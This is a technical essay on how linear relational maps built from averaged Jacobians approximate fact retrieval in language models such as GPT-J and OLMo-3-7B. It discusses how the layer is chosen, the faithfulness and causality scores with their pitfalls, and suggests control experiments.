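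The matrix must also contain some information about the relation. When Rohweder and colleagues took the subject term from a prompt about a country's currency, correct capitals fell from 12 to 6 and correct largest cities from 12 to 5. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may be interchangeable because both pass on information about cities. The currency matrix presumably passes on less of this information, so there is less for the anchor to select from.

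Ravfogel and colleagues describe a theoretical case where the matrix alone would determine which relation's answer is given. In one of their constructions, a subject's vector has a separate block for each relation's answer, and an MLP lets through only the block for the relation in the prompt. With the relation fixed, this amounts to multiplying by a matrix that erases the other blocks, so swapping in another relation's matrix would produce that relation's answer. An anchor couldn't help, because in their setup every possible answer is equally common under every relation. An anchor can distinguish capitals from largest cities only because, for these 22 countries, the two lists of answers have no city in common.

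The experiment also has practical limits. The ordinary map gets only 12 of 22 capitals right, although the model itself gets them all right. The researchers chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the analysis that included many of the same subjects. The tie at 12 capitals was also slightly lucky. Across the 500 redraws of the anchor's references, the borrowed subject term averaged 9.7 correct capitals and the original averaged 10.7. Across the four relations, borrowing reduced the number of correct answers by between one and two on average.

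The mother and father relations would make a stricter test, because the answers to both are people's names and the dataset lists both parents for 748 people. But both maps agree with the model only 7% of the time, so there is almost no agreement for a swap to preserve.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies removed different things, which may explain how Xia and Kalita could drop the bias and still get 90% on morphology even if the anchor selects the relation. Xia and Kalita's bias-only variant keeps s, whereas the anchor-alone condition in OLMo-3-7B has no information about the subject. Rohweder and colleagues never tested a relation's own subject term without its anchor, which would be the counterpart of the matrix-only variant. The constants also differ, since b_β changes with β and the bias in the 2025 study doesn't.

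The results are compatible on factual relations. Dropping the bias lowered the GPT-J maps' score by about a third outside morphology, and in OLMo-3-7B the anchor without a subject term produced none of the cities.

Only Xia and Kalita tested morphology, and their results allow more than one explanation. The counts for -ness fit the idea that the anchor selects the relation, because without the bias the output usually kept the word but lost the ending. The plurals fit it less easily. The plural matrix may convert each noun in its own way, or the constant part of its output, Ws̄, may act as an anchor. All the subjects are singular nouns, so applying the matrix to what they have in common could produce a vector that favors plurals.

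A swap between two morphological relations would settle this. Verbs are suitable because a verb has both a past tense and an -ing form, such as "took" and "taking" for "take". The test should use only verbs whose base, past-tense and -ing forms all begin with different tokens, so that copying the subject can't produce a correct answer. An experimenter would combine the past-tense anchor with the subject term from the -ing relation. If the result is "took", the anchor selects the relation here too.

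If the result is "taking", the relation must come from the borrowed term, and a second swap can show which part of that term is responsible. The experimenter would start from the mean past-tense object state and add only βW(s − s̄), using the W from the -ing relation. If the result changes to "took", the information was in Ws̄, a constant that the matrix-only variant never removed. If the result is still "taking", the matrix itself distinguishes the two relations, and morphology works differently from capitals and largest cities.

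## Which layer to read the subject from

The map reads the subject state from one chosen layer. In the first layers, the state at "Davis" contains little beyond the name, because the MLPs have not yet added information about the trumpet. By the last layers, attention has copied that information to the final position, so changing the state at "Davis" hardly changes the answer. The best layer should come after the MLPs have added most of the information about the subject and before attention has copied most of it to the final position.

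The method always fails if we read the subject after the last layer, because no attention remains to carry information from "Davis" to "the". The Jacobian is then exactly zero, so W is zero, b is the mean of the reference object states, and the map predicts the same instrument for every musician.

Comparing layers adds little computation, because a backward pass from the object state goes through all of them anyway and can return one row of the Jacobian for each layer.

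### The layers selected in GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues list the selected layer for 46 relations in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

| Layer | Relations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | gender of a name, election year of a president |
| 1–3 | 6 | language of a country, capital of a country |
| 4–6 | 19 | sport of an athlete, native language of a person |
| 7–9 | 14 | instrument of a musician, occupation of a person |
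| 10–11 | 5 | largest city of a country, past tense of a verb |

The selected layers range from the embedding (for the gender of a name) to layer 11 (for the past tense of a verb). Layer 1 is selected for the language of a country. The median is layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the network.

Hernandez and colleagues chose these layers by grid search, together with the rank of the inverse used for editing. They maximized causality rather than faithfulness because the two scores then agree better across relations, with a correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.74. However, causality starts to fall at an earlier layer than faithfulness, so the selected layers are probably too early for the best predictions. For the sport of an athlete, the search selected layer 6, although faithfulness remains high from layer 7 to layer 17.

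The selected layers are a poor guide to when a fact appears in the subject state. The selected layer was 3 for capitals and 10 for largest cities, but causality was 0.99 for both. With scores this close to the maximum, several layers may be nearly tied, with the selection depending on small differences between them. The layer selected for the gender of a name is also based on only about 11 test names per trial.

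The map's low scores on raw subject embeddings in the 2023 comparison are better evidence that the embeddings don't yet contain the facts. The search selected the embedding for two relations, which seems to contradict this, but a first name often reveals a person's gender without further processing. For election years, the search may have selected the embedding because it used causality as its criterion. Changing the embedding of a president's last name changes which president the prompt is about before any layer has processed it, so the edit could succeed even if the embedding contained no information about the year. The map's faithfulness for election years was only 0.52.

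The trained probes of Ravfogel and colleagues also improve after the embedding layer. For facts about people, their mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at each model's best layer.

### Why the map fails in late layers

For the prompt "[subject] plays the sport of", the map's faithfulness in GPT-J drops steeply after layer 17. Faithfulness for other relations rises and falls similarly, but at different layers. For a few relations, the map does poorly at every layer. Faithfulness for the relation between a company and its chief executive never exceeds about 6%, so choosing another layer wouldn't help.

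A hidden state has to describe the current word and also help predict the next one. In "Messi plays", knowing Messi's sport is of little use for predicting "plays". Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers erase such facts from the subject state to make room for the prediction, a change in function they call a mode switch.

To test this, they removed the relation's words from the prompt, so that the object followed the subject directly:

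- LeBron James basketball
- Roger Federer tennis
- Lionel Messi

The sport is now the next word after "Messi", so a mode switch should preserve it. Faithfulness did keep improving in the later layers.

But removing the words also puts s and o at the same position, because the last token of the subject is now the last token of the prompt. After the final layer the two states are identical, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix, the bias is zero, and the map returns βs. The decoder head turns βs into the model's own prediction. Faithfulness must therefore reach 100% at the last layer, whether or not a mode switch occurs in ordinary prompts.

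A simpler explanation for the drop is that later layers read little from the subject's position, so the derivative shrinks even if the subject state still contains the sport. As an invented example, suppose attention copies the sport to the final position in four equal parts, at layers 12, 15, 18 and 21.

| Subject state read after layer | Parts still to be copied | Slope compared with layer 10 |
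|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 |

The Jacobian includes only the subject information that attention has not yet copied. Hernandez and colleagues kept β at 2.25 for every layer of GPT-J, so as the slope shrinks, the anchor has more influence and the map returns the same sport for more athletes. A larger β could compensate at layer 19 but not after layer 21.

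This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies measured how the derivative from subject to answer changes across GPT-J's layers. Several results support it indirectly:

- *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers. Attention contributes most at the last token in the middle layers, while MLPs at that token matter most in late layers.
- *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) finds that earlier tokens matter much more in the bottom layers than in the top ones. Skipping attention in the top layers often did little harm to answers about capitals, although it reduced arithmetic to chance.
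- Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian between pairs of positions in Qwen3-8B. The total falls with depth, and in later layers more of it comes from a position's effect on its own final state. A relational map depends on the effect of one position on another.

The most direct evidence is that replacing GPT-J's entire subject state with another subject's also changed the answer less often in deeper layers. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to information that had already left that position. The replacement doesn't use a linear map, so a poor approximation can't explain why it failed more often. The model's answer must depend less on the state at that position in deeper layers.

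The subject state also seems to retain facts about the subject beyond layer 17. At layer 22, GPT-J's state for Joe Montana still decoded to words such as "football", and Geva and colleagues found "piano" and "music" in the state for the pianist Ferruccio Busoni. These are selected examples from other prompts, but they are hard to reconcile with complete erasure.

A mode switch may still account for part of the drop. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences stating facts. A linear probe recovered the right answer from the subject 71% of the time before the layer and 52% after it. Much like Hernandez and colleagues, they attribute the loss to training, which at the subject's position rewards predicting the next word of the sentence rather than the answer. But in this small model no later layer uses the subject's position, so keeping the facts there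 would serve no purpose. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can overwrite a fact without hurting its predictions once it has copied the fact elsewhere.

### How newer results compare

Later studies also measured how their results vary by layer, but they measured different things.

| Study | Map | Read from | Target | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J, sports | Averaged Jacobian | Last token of the subject | Model's top token | 7–17 of 28 |
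| Ravfogel and colleagues, three models, T-REx | Trained affine map | Average over the subject's tokens | Decoder-head row for the right answer | About 75% of depth |
| Valer and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Trained probe | Last token of a sentence | Model's probabilities for a few answers | Early to middle |
| Yan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Averaged Jacobian | Tokens throughout a text | Final states at the same and later positions | Error lowest near the output |

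In the T-REx experiment, the probes' scores rise through the middle layers, level off and dip slightly at the final layer, without a drop like the one in GPT-J. If these models erased facts from the subject in their later layers, the probes should have failed as well, because a probe can only use what is in the state.

However, a trained probe can read that information even if the model doesn't use it, and this alone could explain the difference between the curves. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the probes did best at the last layer for all five categories of subject. At that layer, the Jacobian from the subject to any later position is zero, so the Jacobian method can't use the state that works best for the probes.

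The exact best layer also means little when scores barely differ across layers. In Phi-4, the best layer was 12 of 40 for people and 40 of 40 for companies.

Valer and colleagues found that the best layer depended on the property they probed for. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for a sentence's language and tense already did well in early layers, while probes for subjectivity and truth peaked in the middle layers. In the last layers, the predicted probabilities often became less accurate, but the top answers changed little.

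Yan and colleagues found that errors in Qwen3-8B shrink towards the output. These results don't necessarily contradict the late drop in faithfulness, because their target includes the final state at the same position as the source, as in the prompts without relation words. At the last layer, this part of the function is exactly the identity, so a linear map has no error there.

Even for a relational map, a linear approximation can have a smaller error and be less faithful. When s is read from the last layer, the object state does not depend on it. F is then constant, so an approximation with an averaged Jacobian of zero has no error. But it gives the same output for a tennis player and a footballer, because the information that distinguishes them reaches the object state by another route. Faithfulness requires F to be close to linear and to depend strongly on the subject state.

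The most comparable newer studies reran the Jacobian method itself. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that layer 17, about halfway through the network, was best for 15 of 28 relations. The best layers for the rest were spread over the five other candidates, from 5 to 23. Valer and colleagues tried five layers per model and selected the middle layer in seven of eight cases. Both studies chose layers by agreement with the model's answers, which probably explains part of the difference from GPT-J's median of layer 6, but the models and prompts also differ.

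### Choosing the layer without inflating the score

As with β, choosing the layer on the same subjects that are later scored makes the map look better than it is. Suppose each of six layers gives a map that is right for 75% of subjects. If their errors are independent, the best of the six will score about 88% on average with 16 test subjects and about 79% with 200. In practice, neighboring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation should be smaller, but it still affects relations with few subjects the most.

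The problem is greater for Rohweder and colleagues, who chose the layer and β together to maximize faithfulness. They also scored every subject of a relation, including the eight references and the eight subjects in the example sentences. In the capital-city relation, these make up two-thirds of the 24 countries. For GPT-J, the problem affects Hernandez and colleagues' faithfulness scores less than their causality scores, because they selected layers for causality.

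A clean protocol would divide the subjects into three groups. The first supplies the Jacobians and example sentences, the second is used to choose the layer and β, and the third is scored once, after all settings are fixed. The criterion for choosing the layer should match the claim, so if the claim is about prediction, the criterion should be faithfulness.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer to this. It fits an affine map for each relation from the subject state and scores it on held-out examples. It uses the same main layer for every relation, which prevents tuning the layer to each one. The paper also warns that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the map keep giving the same default answer. The score of the best constant answer should therefore appear beside the map's score.

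Twenty-four countries are too few to divide into three useful groups. For a relation with so few examples, the experimenter could choose the layer using other relations and test on all the remaining countries. When choosing a layer for capitals, the experimenter should also exclude other relations about countries, because they share many of the same subjects. The layer chosen this way may not be the best one for capitals, in which case the score will be somewhat too low.

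## Faithfulness as a test of the map

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model produce the same next token. For a subject state s in context c, the two tokens are

model's token = argmax D(F(s, c))

map's token = argmax D(βWs + b),

where argmax selects the token with the highest score. A subject counts as 1 if the tokens match and as 0 if they don't, and faithfulness is the mean over subjects.

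For example, to score Cat Stevens on the instrument relation, we run GPT-J on a prompt that ends in "Cat Stevens plays the", and it continues with "guitar". We then take s at "Stevens", compute βWs + b and apply the decoder head. The example counts as a match only if the top token is "guitar", so a close second does not count. The capital-city relation has 16 test countries per trial, so a trial with 14 matches has a faithfulness of 0.875.

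The map is meant to describe the model, so it has to match the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. If GPT-J incorrectly continued a prompt with "drums", the map would have to produce "drums" too. In the 2023 study, Hernandez and colleagues scored only facts that GPT-J completes correctly, so the model's answer was always the true one. Rohweder and colleagues scored every fact, so their results include the model's mistakes.

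### Results by relation

Hernandez and colleagues report that in 48% of relations, the maps recover the answers for most subjects. "Most" seems to mean more than 60%, since 22 of the 46 relations with published GPT-J scores (48%) are above 0.60, while 31 are above 0.50. The mean score is 0.59 when all relations are weighted equally, so the 11 names in the gender relation count as much as the 800 or so landmarks in the continent relation. Weighting each relation by its number of scored facts lowers the mean to about 0.49, because several of the largest relations have low scores.

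| Relation | Possible answers | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | – |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| University of a person | 69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Continent of a landmark | 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
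| Father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The OLMo-3-7B scores come from Rohweder and colleagues' October 2026 reproduction. The highest and lowest scores, 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, are much the same as in GPT-J. The ranking of relations was also fairly stable across the three models in the 2023 study. GPT-J's ranking correlated at 0.85 with GPT-2 XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's, though those two correlated at only 0.58 with each other.

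Over the 28 relations in the reproduction, mean faithfulness is about 0.66 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.52 for GPT-J. This difference isn't good evidence that the newer model is more linear, because only Rohweder and colleagues tuned the settings for each relation to maximize faithfulness.

### First tokens and constant answers

Both studies compare only the first token of the answer. This is most misleading for universities, since 29 of the 69 in the dataset begin with "University". OLMo-3-7B gives that token for 54 of the 91 people. A map that ignored the person and always produced "University" would match the model 59% of the time, which equals the estimated map's faithfulness. The score for this relation is therefore not evidence that the map extracts anything about a person's education. Hernandez and colleagues had warned that this relation's score would be too high.

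Numbers can cause an even larger error. Rohweder and colleagues first got a perfect faithfulness score for the birth years and election years of presidents. OLMo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the score only showed that the map and the model both predicted a space. When they moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. The corrected test still compares only tokens like "174", which give the decade but not the year. Hernandez and colleagues left out both relations for LLaMA-13B because its tokenizer splits years into digits, and nearly all the answers start with "1".

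First-token scoring makes the low scores for parents more striking. The 962 mothers have only 380 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so a map could get credit for the wrong mother if her name starts with the same token. The map still matches GPT-J only 14% of the time.

Matches are also easier when a relation has few possible answers. In OLMo-3-7B, the map for the gender of a name matches the model on 10 of 19 names, about as many as choosing between two answers at random would match. Matches are easier, too, when one answer is much more common than the others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* leaves out the continent relation because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. GPT-J answers about 800 of the 939 test landmarks correctly. Even if all its mistakes were about landmarks in Antarctica, Antarctica would still be the answer for roughly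 69% of the landmarks scored. The map's faithfulness of 0.56 is therefore lower than that of a map that always answers "Antarctica".

Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps consistently did better than random guessing. A harder baseline is to always give the model's most common answer in the training facts. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* uses this baseline for 28 relations in four chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. On held-out facts that the models get right, its fitted maps had a mean faithfulness of 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the baseline. Some relations had as few as three facts to score, so the means are more reliable than the scores of individual relations.

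We can correct for the constant answer by computing

(faithfulness − constant score) / (1 − constant score).

The value is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for a map that does no better than the constant. For the four chat models, the mean scores give values of 0.41 to 0.46. For universities in OLMo-3-7B, the value is 0.

### The subjects behind a score

Including the subjects used to estimate and tune the map can raise its score, and Rohweder and colleagues did include them (see the section on layers). For capitals, they report 87.5%, or 21 of 24 countries, but they had used 16 of the 24 for either a Jacobian or an example sentence. If the map was right for all 16, it was right for only five of the other eight. They don't report the two groups separately, so the map could have been right for anywhere from five to all eight of those countries.

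Second, faithfulness depends on how well known the subjects are. In the swap experiment with 22 countries, the ordinary map gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset but only five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. For some of the added countries, the map repeated the country's name, as with Kazakhstan, or gave an associated city, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. The sample is small, but these results suggest 0.88 describes the 24 countries in the dataset better than it describes countries in general.

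Ambiguous names may lower faithfulness scores. Rohweder and colleagues read subject states through Jacobians computed with the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for". For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token was "whistlebl". They suggest the model associated the surname with the law firm Thommessen, known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, the top tokens were about computer-controlled (CNC) machining.

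Such a mix-up needn't lower faithfulness, because the map's output only has to match the model's. But suppose the model predicts "actor" for Thommessen because the prompt's example sentences are about actors. The map starts from a state that mostly describes a law firm, and may well produce something else. The mismatch then looks like a failure of linearity, although the model mistook the subject. Keeping only facts that the model gets right removes some of these cases, but not those where its prediction is right by luck. Rohweder and colleagues describe individual examples without counting them, so we can't say how much ambiguous names lower the faithfulness score for occupations.

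### Beyond the top token

Faithfulness compares only the top token of the model with the top token of the map. Suppose the model gives "trumpet" a probability of 51% and "piano" 49%, while the map gives "trumpet" 49% and "piano" 51%. The map scores 0, even though it has almost reproduced the model's output. If the model gives "trumpet" 95% and the map gives it 20%, with every other token lower, the map scores 1. Cases like the first are probably more common for relations with several good answers, such as the color of a fruit.

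Other measures use more of the output. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* also records the log probability the map assigns to the correct answer, and Valer and colleagues compare the probabilities of all allowed answers. For individual facts, Rohweder and colleagues use the rank of the answer in the map's output, which distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

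### One name for several tests

Papers also use "faithfulness" for different comparisons, and some related scores look comparable when they aren't.

| Study | Map | Must match | Facts scored | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J | Jacobian | Model's token | Those the model gets right | 0.59 |
| Rohweder and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | Jacobian | Model's token | All | 0.66 |
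| *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, four models | Fitted | Model's token | Held-out facts the model gets right | 0.53–0.56 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, three models | Fitted | True answer | Held-out facts with the true answer in the model's top three | 0.53–0.55 |
| Christ and colleagues, GPT-J | Jacobian | True answer | No filter stated | 0.41 |

Christ and colleagues score against the true object, so their mean of 0.41 isn't comparable with the 2023 study's 0.59, although both describe Jacobian maps in GPT-J. The difference in scoring alone could account for most of the gap. GPT-J completes about 69% of the test facts in this dataset correctly, averaged over relations, so a perfect copy of it would get about 0.69 if Christ and colleagues scored every fact.

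We can estimate how the 2023 maps would score under the newer definition by multiplying each relation's faithfulness by GPT-J's accuracy on that relation. This assumes a map is never right when GPT-J is wrong. The mean then drops from 0.59 to about 0.45, close to 0.41.

Ravfogel and colleagues' filter has a milder version of this problem. It keeps a fact if the true answer is among the model's three most likely tokens. When the true answer ranks second or third, a perfect copy of the model scores 0 on that fact.

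### What high and low scores show

High faithfulness shows that one affine map, applied to the subject state s, predicts the model's top token for the subjects tested. If the score is also well above that of the best constant answer, the map must be using information about the subject. An intervention is needed to show that the model relies on the same directions in s, although faithfulness and editing success are strongly correlated across relations.

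Low faithfulness is harder to interpret. GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but none of the five methods in the 2023 comparison matched its answers more than 6% of the time, whatever the layer or the reference subjects. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model decodes this relation in a more complicated, nonlinear way. The relations with the lowest faithfulness have names of people or companies as answers, and they suggested that these sets of names may be too large to encode linearly at a single layer.

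A larger set of possible answers lowers the faithfulness score even if the map is no less accurate. Suppose the map scores the model's answer 2 points higher on average than each rival, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The more rivals there are, the less likely the model's answer is to score highest.

| Possible answers | Expected faithfulness |
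|---|---|
| 2 | 92% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 12% |

The map is equally good in every row, but the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to score high by chance. The GPT-J results show a similar decline. Mean faithfulness is 0.76 for the 14 relations with at most ten possible answers, 0.58 for the 28 with 14 to 100, and 0.12 for the four with more than 100.

The number of possible answers can't fully explain the differences in faithfulness between relations. Comparatives have 57 possible answers and a faithfulness of 0.98, while the relation between a task and its tool has 51 and a faithfulness of 0.29. In OLMo-3-7B, the average number of subjects per answer correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36).

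The same confusion affects attempts to link faithfulness to behavior. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tests the four chat models with questions about invented people, companies and stars. Across 15 relations, the models made up answers more often when faithfulness was higher, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.83. The paper proposes that a linear relation makes it easy to produce a plausible answer for an unknown subject. But a plausible answer is also easy to produce when there are few to choose from. The paper checked this with a related measure of linearity, based on the angle between the map's output and the object's representation. Its association with made-up answers remained statistically significant under five of six controls for the set of answers, but not after controlling for the effective number of answers.

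The third possible reason for a low score is a poor estimate. All five methods in the 2023 comparison used at most eight examples, so their shared failure on chief executives doesn't rule out a better linear map. Jacobian maps matched GPT-J on only 41% of constellations of stars and 36% of countries of landmarks, but fitted maps had angle-based scores of 0.92 and 0.94 on these relations, compared with 0.69 for fathers and 0.62 for chief executives. The estimate may therefore be the problem for constellations and landmark countries. This evidence is weak because the angle can improve when the map's output moves towards constellations in general, without finding the right one.

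### Controls that separate the explanations

An experimenter could remove the effect of the number of answers by testing every relation with the same number of alternatives. For each subject, the test would compare the map's score for the model's answer with its scores for nine other answers drawn at random from the relation. A map that carried no information about the subject would be right about 10% of the time. If the map for fathers were right 70% of the time, the large set of names would explain much of its low faithfulness, whereas 12% would show that the map fails even with only ten candidates. All ten answers should start with different tokens, and each alternative should be equally likely to be drawn, however common it is, so that the constant part of the map has no advantage.

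For universities, the prompt could end in "University of", much as Rohweder and colleagues moved the space when the answers were years. The next token would then have to distinguish Chicago from Michigan. This works only for people whose university has a name of that form, but it avoids the need to generate a full name, which the map can't do because it predicts a single token.

If the score remains low, the next step is to check whether s contains the answer in a form that the model uses. The experimenter replaces all of s with another subject's state and sees whether the model's answer changes to match the new subject. If it doesn't, the answer depends on other parts of the prompt, and even a well-estimated map from s can't capture how the model finds it.

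If the answer does change, the remaining possibilities are a nonlinear step and a bad estimate. We can test for nonlinearity without estimating W at all. Take two subject states, s₁ and s₂, and insert mixtures of them into the same prompt. If F is affine, then

F((1 − t)s₁ + ts₂) = (1 − t)F(s₁) + tF(s₂)

for every t between 0 and 1, so the object state moves in a straight line at constant speed. The test needs several values of t. In the earlier example of saturation, tanh(2s) between −1 and 1, the midpoint lies exactly on the straight line. Three quarters of the way along, the function is 0.76 and the line gives 0.48.

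If the object states follow the straight line for most pairs of subjects but the Jacobian map is still unfaithful, the problem is the estimate. If the object states don't follow the line, the step is nonlinear, at least between those subjects. A linear map could still predict the right tokens, because faithfulness depends only on the output at actual subjects, not on the path between them. Ruling out such a map would require a regression on many more subjects than the model has dimensions, and the 2023 dataset is too small for that.

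## Causality as a test of the map

A map can predict answers from information that the model doesn't use, as the example of birthplaces and trumpets showed. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, therefore tests directions by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports cases in language models where a concept was present in the hidden states but steering had no effect.

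A map built from derivatives is less exposed to this problem, but a derivative describes a tiny change, and changing the subject from a trumpeter to a guitarist is a large one. The causality score tests whether the map works for large changes. Hernandez and colleagues invert the map to find an edit to the subject state that should produce a different, chosen answer, and count how often the model then gives that answer.

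### Deriving the edit

Let s and o be the subject and object states for Miles Davis, and s′ and o′ those for Cat Stevens. If the map is accurate for both, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the bias:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s).

The edit that turns the Davis state into the Stevens state is therefore

Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Hernandez and colleagues drop the division by β and use W⁻¹(o′ − o), because they found that the edit had to be magnified to work well. In GPT-J, where β is 2.25, their edit is 2.25 times as long as the one they derived. They give no success rate for the shorter edit.

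This seems to conflict with the idea that βW is the true slope. If it were, the shorter edit would produce o′ exactly, and the longer one would overshoot. Overshooting may do no harm, since the test depends only on which token ranks first, but it shouldn't help. The model therefore seems to respond less strongly to a change in s than βW predicts. Alternatively, the approximate inverse used in practice may omit part of the edit, and the extra length makes up for it. In either case, a high causality score is evidence about the directions in W and not about β, which isn't in the edit formula.

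An edit can be far too long and still pass the test, as the earlier saturation example shows, tanh(2s) with subjects at −1 and 1. The averaged slope is 0.14, so the undivided edit moves s from −1 to about 12.6, when the target is at 1. That is nearly seven times as long as needed, but the output is still almost right, at 1.00 instead of 0.96.

### Why a full inverse fails

We can write any square matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and Σ scales each coordinate by a number called a singular value. The inverse divides by these numbers, so when a singular value is very small, the inverse greatly magnifies whatever lies in the corresponding direction, including errors.

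For example, let W multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.01, and let the true difference between two subject states be (2, 1). The object states should then differ by (20, 0.01). Suppose an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate makes the measured difference (20, 0.11).

| Method | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | – | – | (2, 1) |
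| Full inverse | 20 / 10 | 0.11 / 0.01 | (2, 11) |
| Keeping only the larger singular value | 20 / 10 | set to 0 | (2, 0) |

The full inverse is wrong by 10 in the second coordinate, and the truncated inverse by only 1. Truncation also causes little error in the output, because W maps (2, 0) to (20, 0), which is almost the same as (20, 0.01).

If the model were linear, the extra 10 units would be harmless, because W would shrink them back to 0.1. But a transformer is nonlinear, so a subject state that far from any real one may produce an unrelated output. Layer normalization makes this worse, because a large error in one direction shrinks the useful part of the edit in another.

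Errors are unavoidable because the object states for Davis and Stevens differ in more than the instrument, the step between s and o is not exactly affine, and an average of eight Jacobians estimates the weakest directions poorly. Hernandez and colleagues therefore use a low-rank pseudoinverse, written W†, which inverts only the largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. Its rank is the number of singular values it keeps.

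In GPT-J, causality rises with rank up to about 256 and then falls, while faithfulness rises at first and then levels off. We would expect this difference from the example, because the small singular values add almost nothing when the map is applied, so including them does no harm, but they contribute the most when it is inverted.

The ranks selected for individual relations range from 17, for the gender of a name, to 243, for antonyms. The median is 114, less than 3% of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. Relations with only two answers tend to need fewer directions. A single direction could in principle separate two answers, but even these relations use at least 17.

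### The test in GPT-J

To change Davis's instrument to the guitar, the experimenter runs the model on both musicians' prompts to obtain o and o′, then computes W†(o′ − o). The experimenter adds this vector only to the state at "Davis" after one chosen layer, then runs the remaining layers. The edit succeeds only if the first token of "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction.

Causality averaged 0.81 across relations, with a standard deviation of 0.22. This score is somewhat optimistic because it was also used to choose each relation's layer and rank.

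They compared the edit with three ways of replacing the Davis state entirely:

- inserting the Stevens state s′, which they call the oracle
- inserting o′, the object state for Stevens
- inserting the row of the decoder head's matrix for "guitar".

If the map is accurate, the edited state should act like s′. For the plotted relations, the edit's success closely followed the oracle's as it rose and fell across layers. The two methods that insert the answer directly behaved differently.

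The researchers also looked at the text GPT-J wrote after an edit. When they changed Siri's creator from Apple to Google, the model wrote that Siri had become a huge success within Google Maps. The edit therefore affected more than one token, and the text remained fluent. These are selected examples, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as qualitative.

### Leakage from earlier layers

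An edit at "Davis" doesn't change what attention has already copied to later positions, so the final position receives information about both the original trumpeter and the new guitarist. Hernandez and colleagues call this "leakage". It grows with depth and weakens both the edit and the oracle.

A low causality score at a late layer may therefore be weak evidence about the map's quality, and is best compared with the oracle's score. If the edit and the oracle both succeed 40% of the time, the map could be excellent, but if the oracle succeeds 90% of the time and the edit 40%, the inverse has failed.

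The oracle need not be an upper bound, though Hernandez and colleagues describe it as one. If, as before, o = As + Bc, where c stands for the other states in the prompt, then inserting s′ produces As′ + Bc, which still contains Davis's contribution through c. Inverting A gives a change in s that produces all of o′ − o, including the part that normally arrives through c. An accurate inverse could therefore succeed where the oracle fails. This would also partly explain why the edit needs to be longer, since the change to s has to outweigh Davis's contribution through c.

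### Where faithfulness and causality disagree

| Relation, GPT-J | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age associated with an occupation | 2 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Country of a city | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Tool for a task | 51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
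| Father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Constellation of a star | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Causality is higher than faithfulness in 44 of the 46 relations with published scores. One reason is that the edit uses only the difference between two object states, so the bias cancels. A map with a good W and a poor b can therefore give the wrong country for a city but still give the right direction for changing the country the model outputs. Another reason is that nonlinear steps in the rest of the model can turn a rough edit into a definite answer, as the flat part of tanh did above.

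The result for cities may also be due to the choice of layer. The search selected layer 2 for this relation, so the edit may simply change which city the prompt is about, as with the presidents' election years.

When a relation has only two possible answers, the target is always the other one, so pushing the state away from the original answer may be enough to produce it. Causality is between 0.94 and 1.00 for all four such relations.

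The map is better at predicting the model's answer about a star's constellation than at editing it. A star's name can contain its constellation, as in rho01 Cnc, where "Cnc" stands for Cancer. If the name is split into several tokens, attention may read the constellation from the earlier ones, which the edit doesn't change. The oracle would fail for the same reason, so its score for this relation would show whether the map is at fault.

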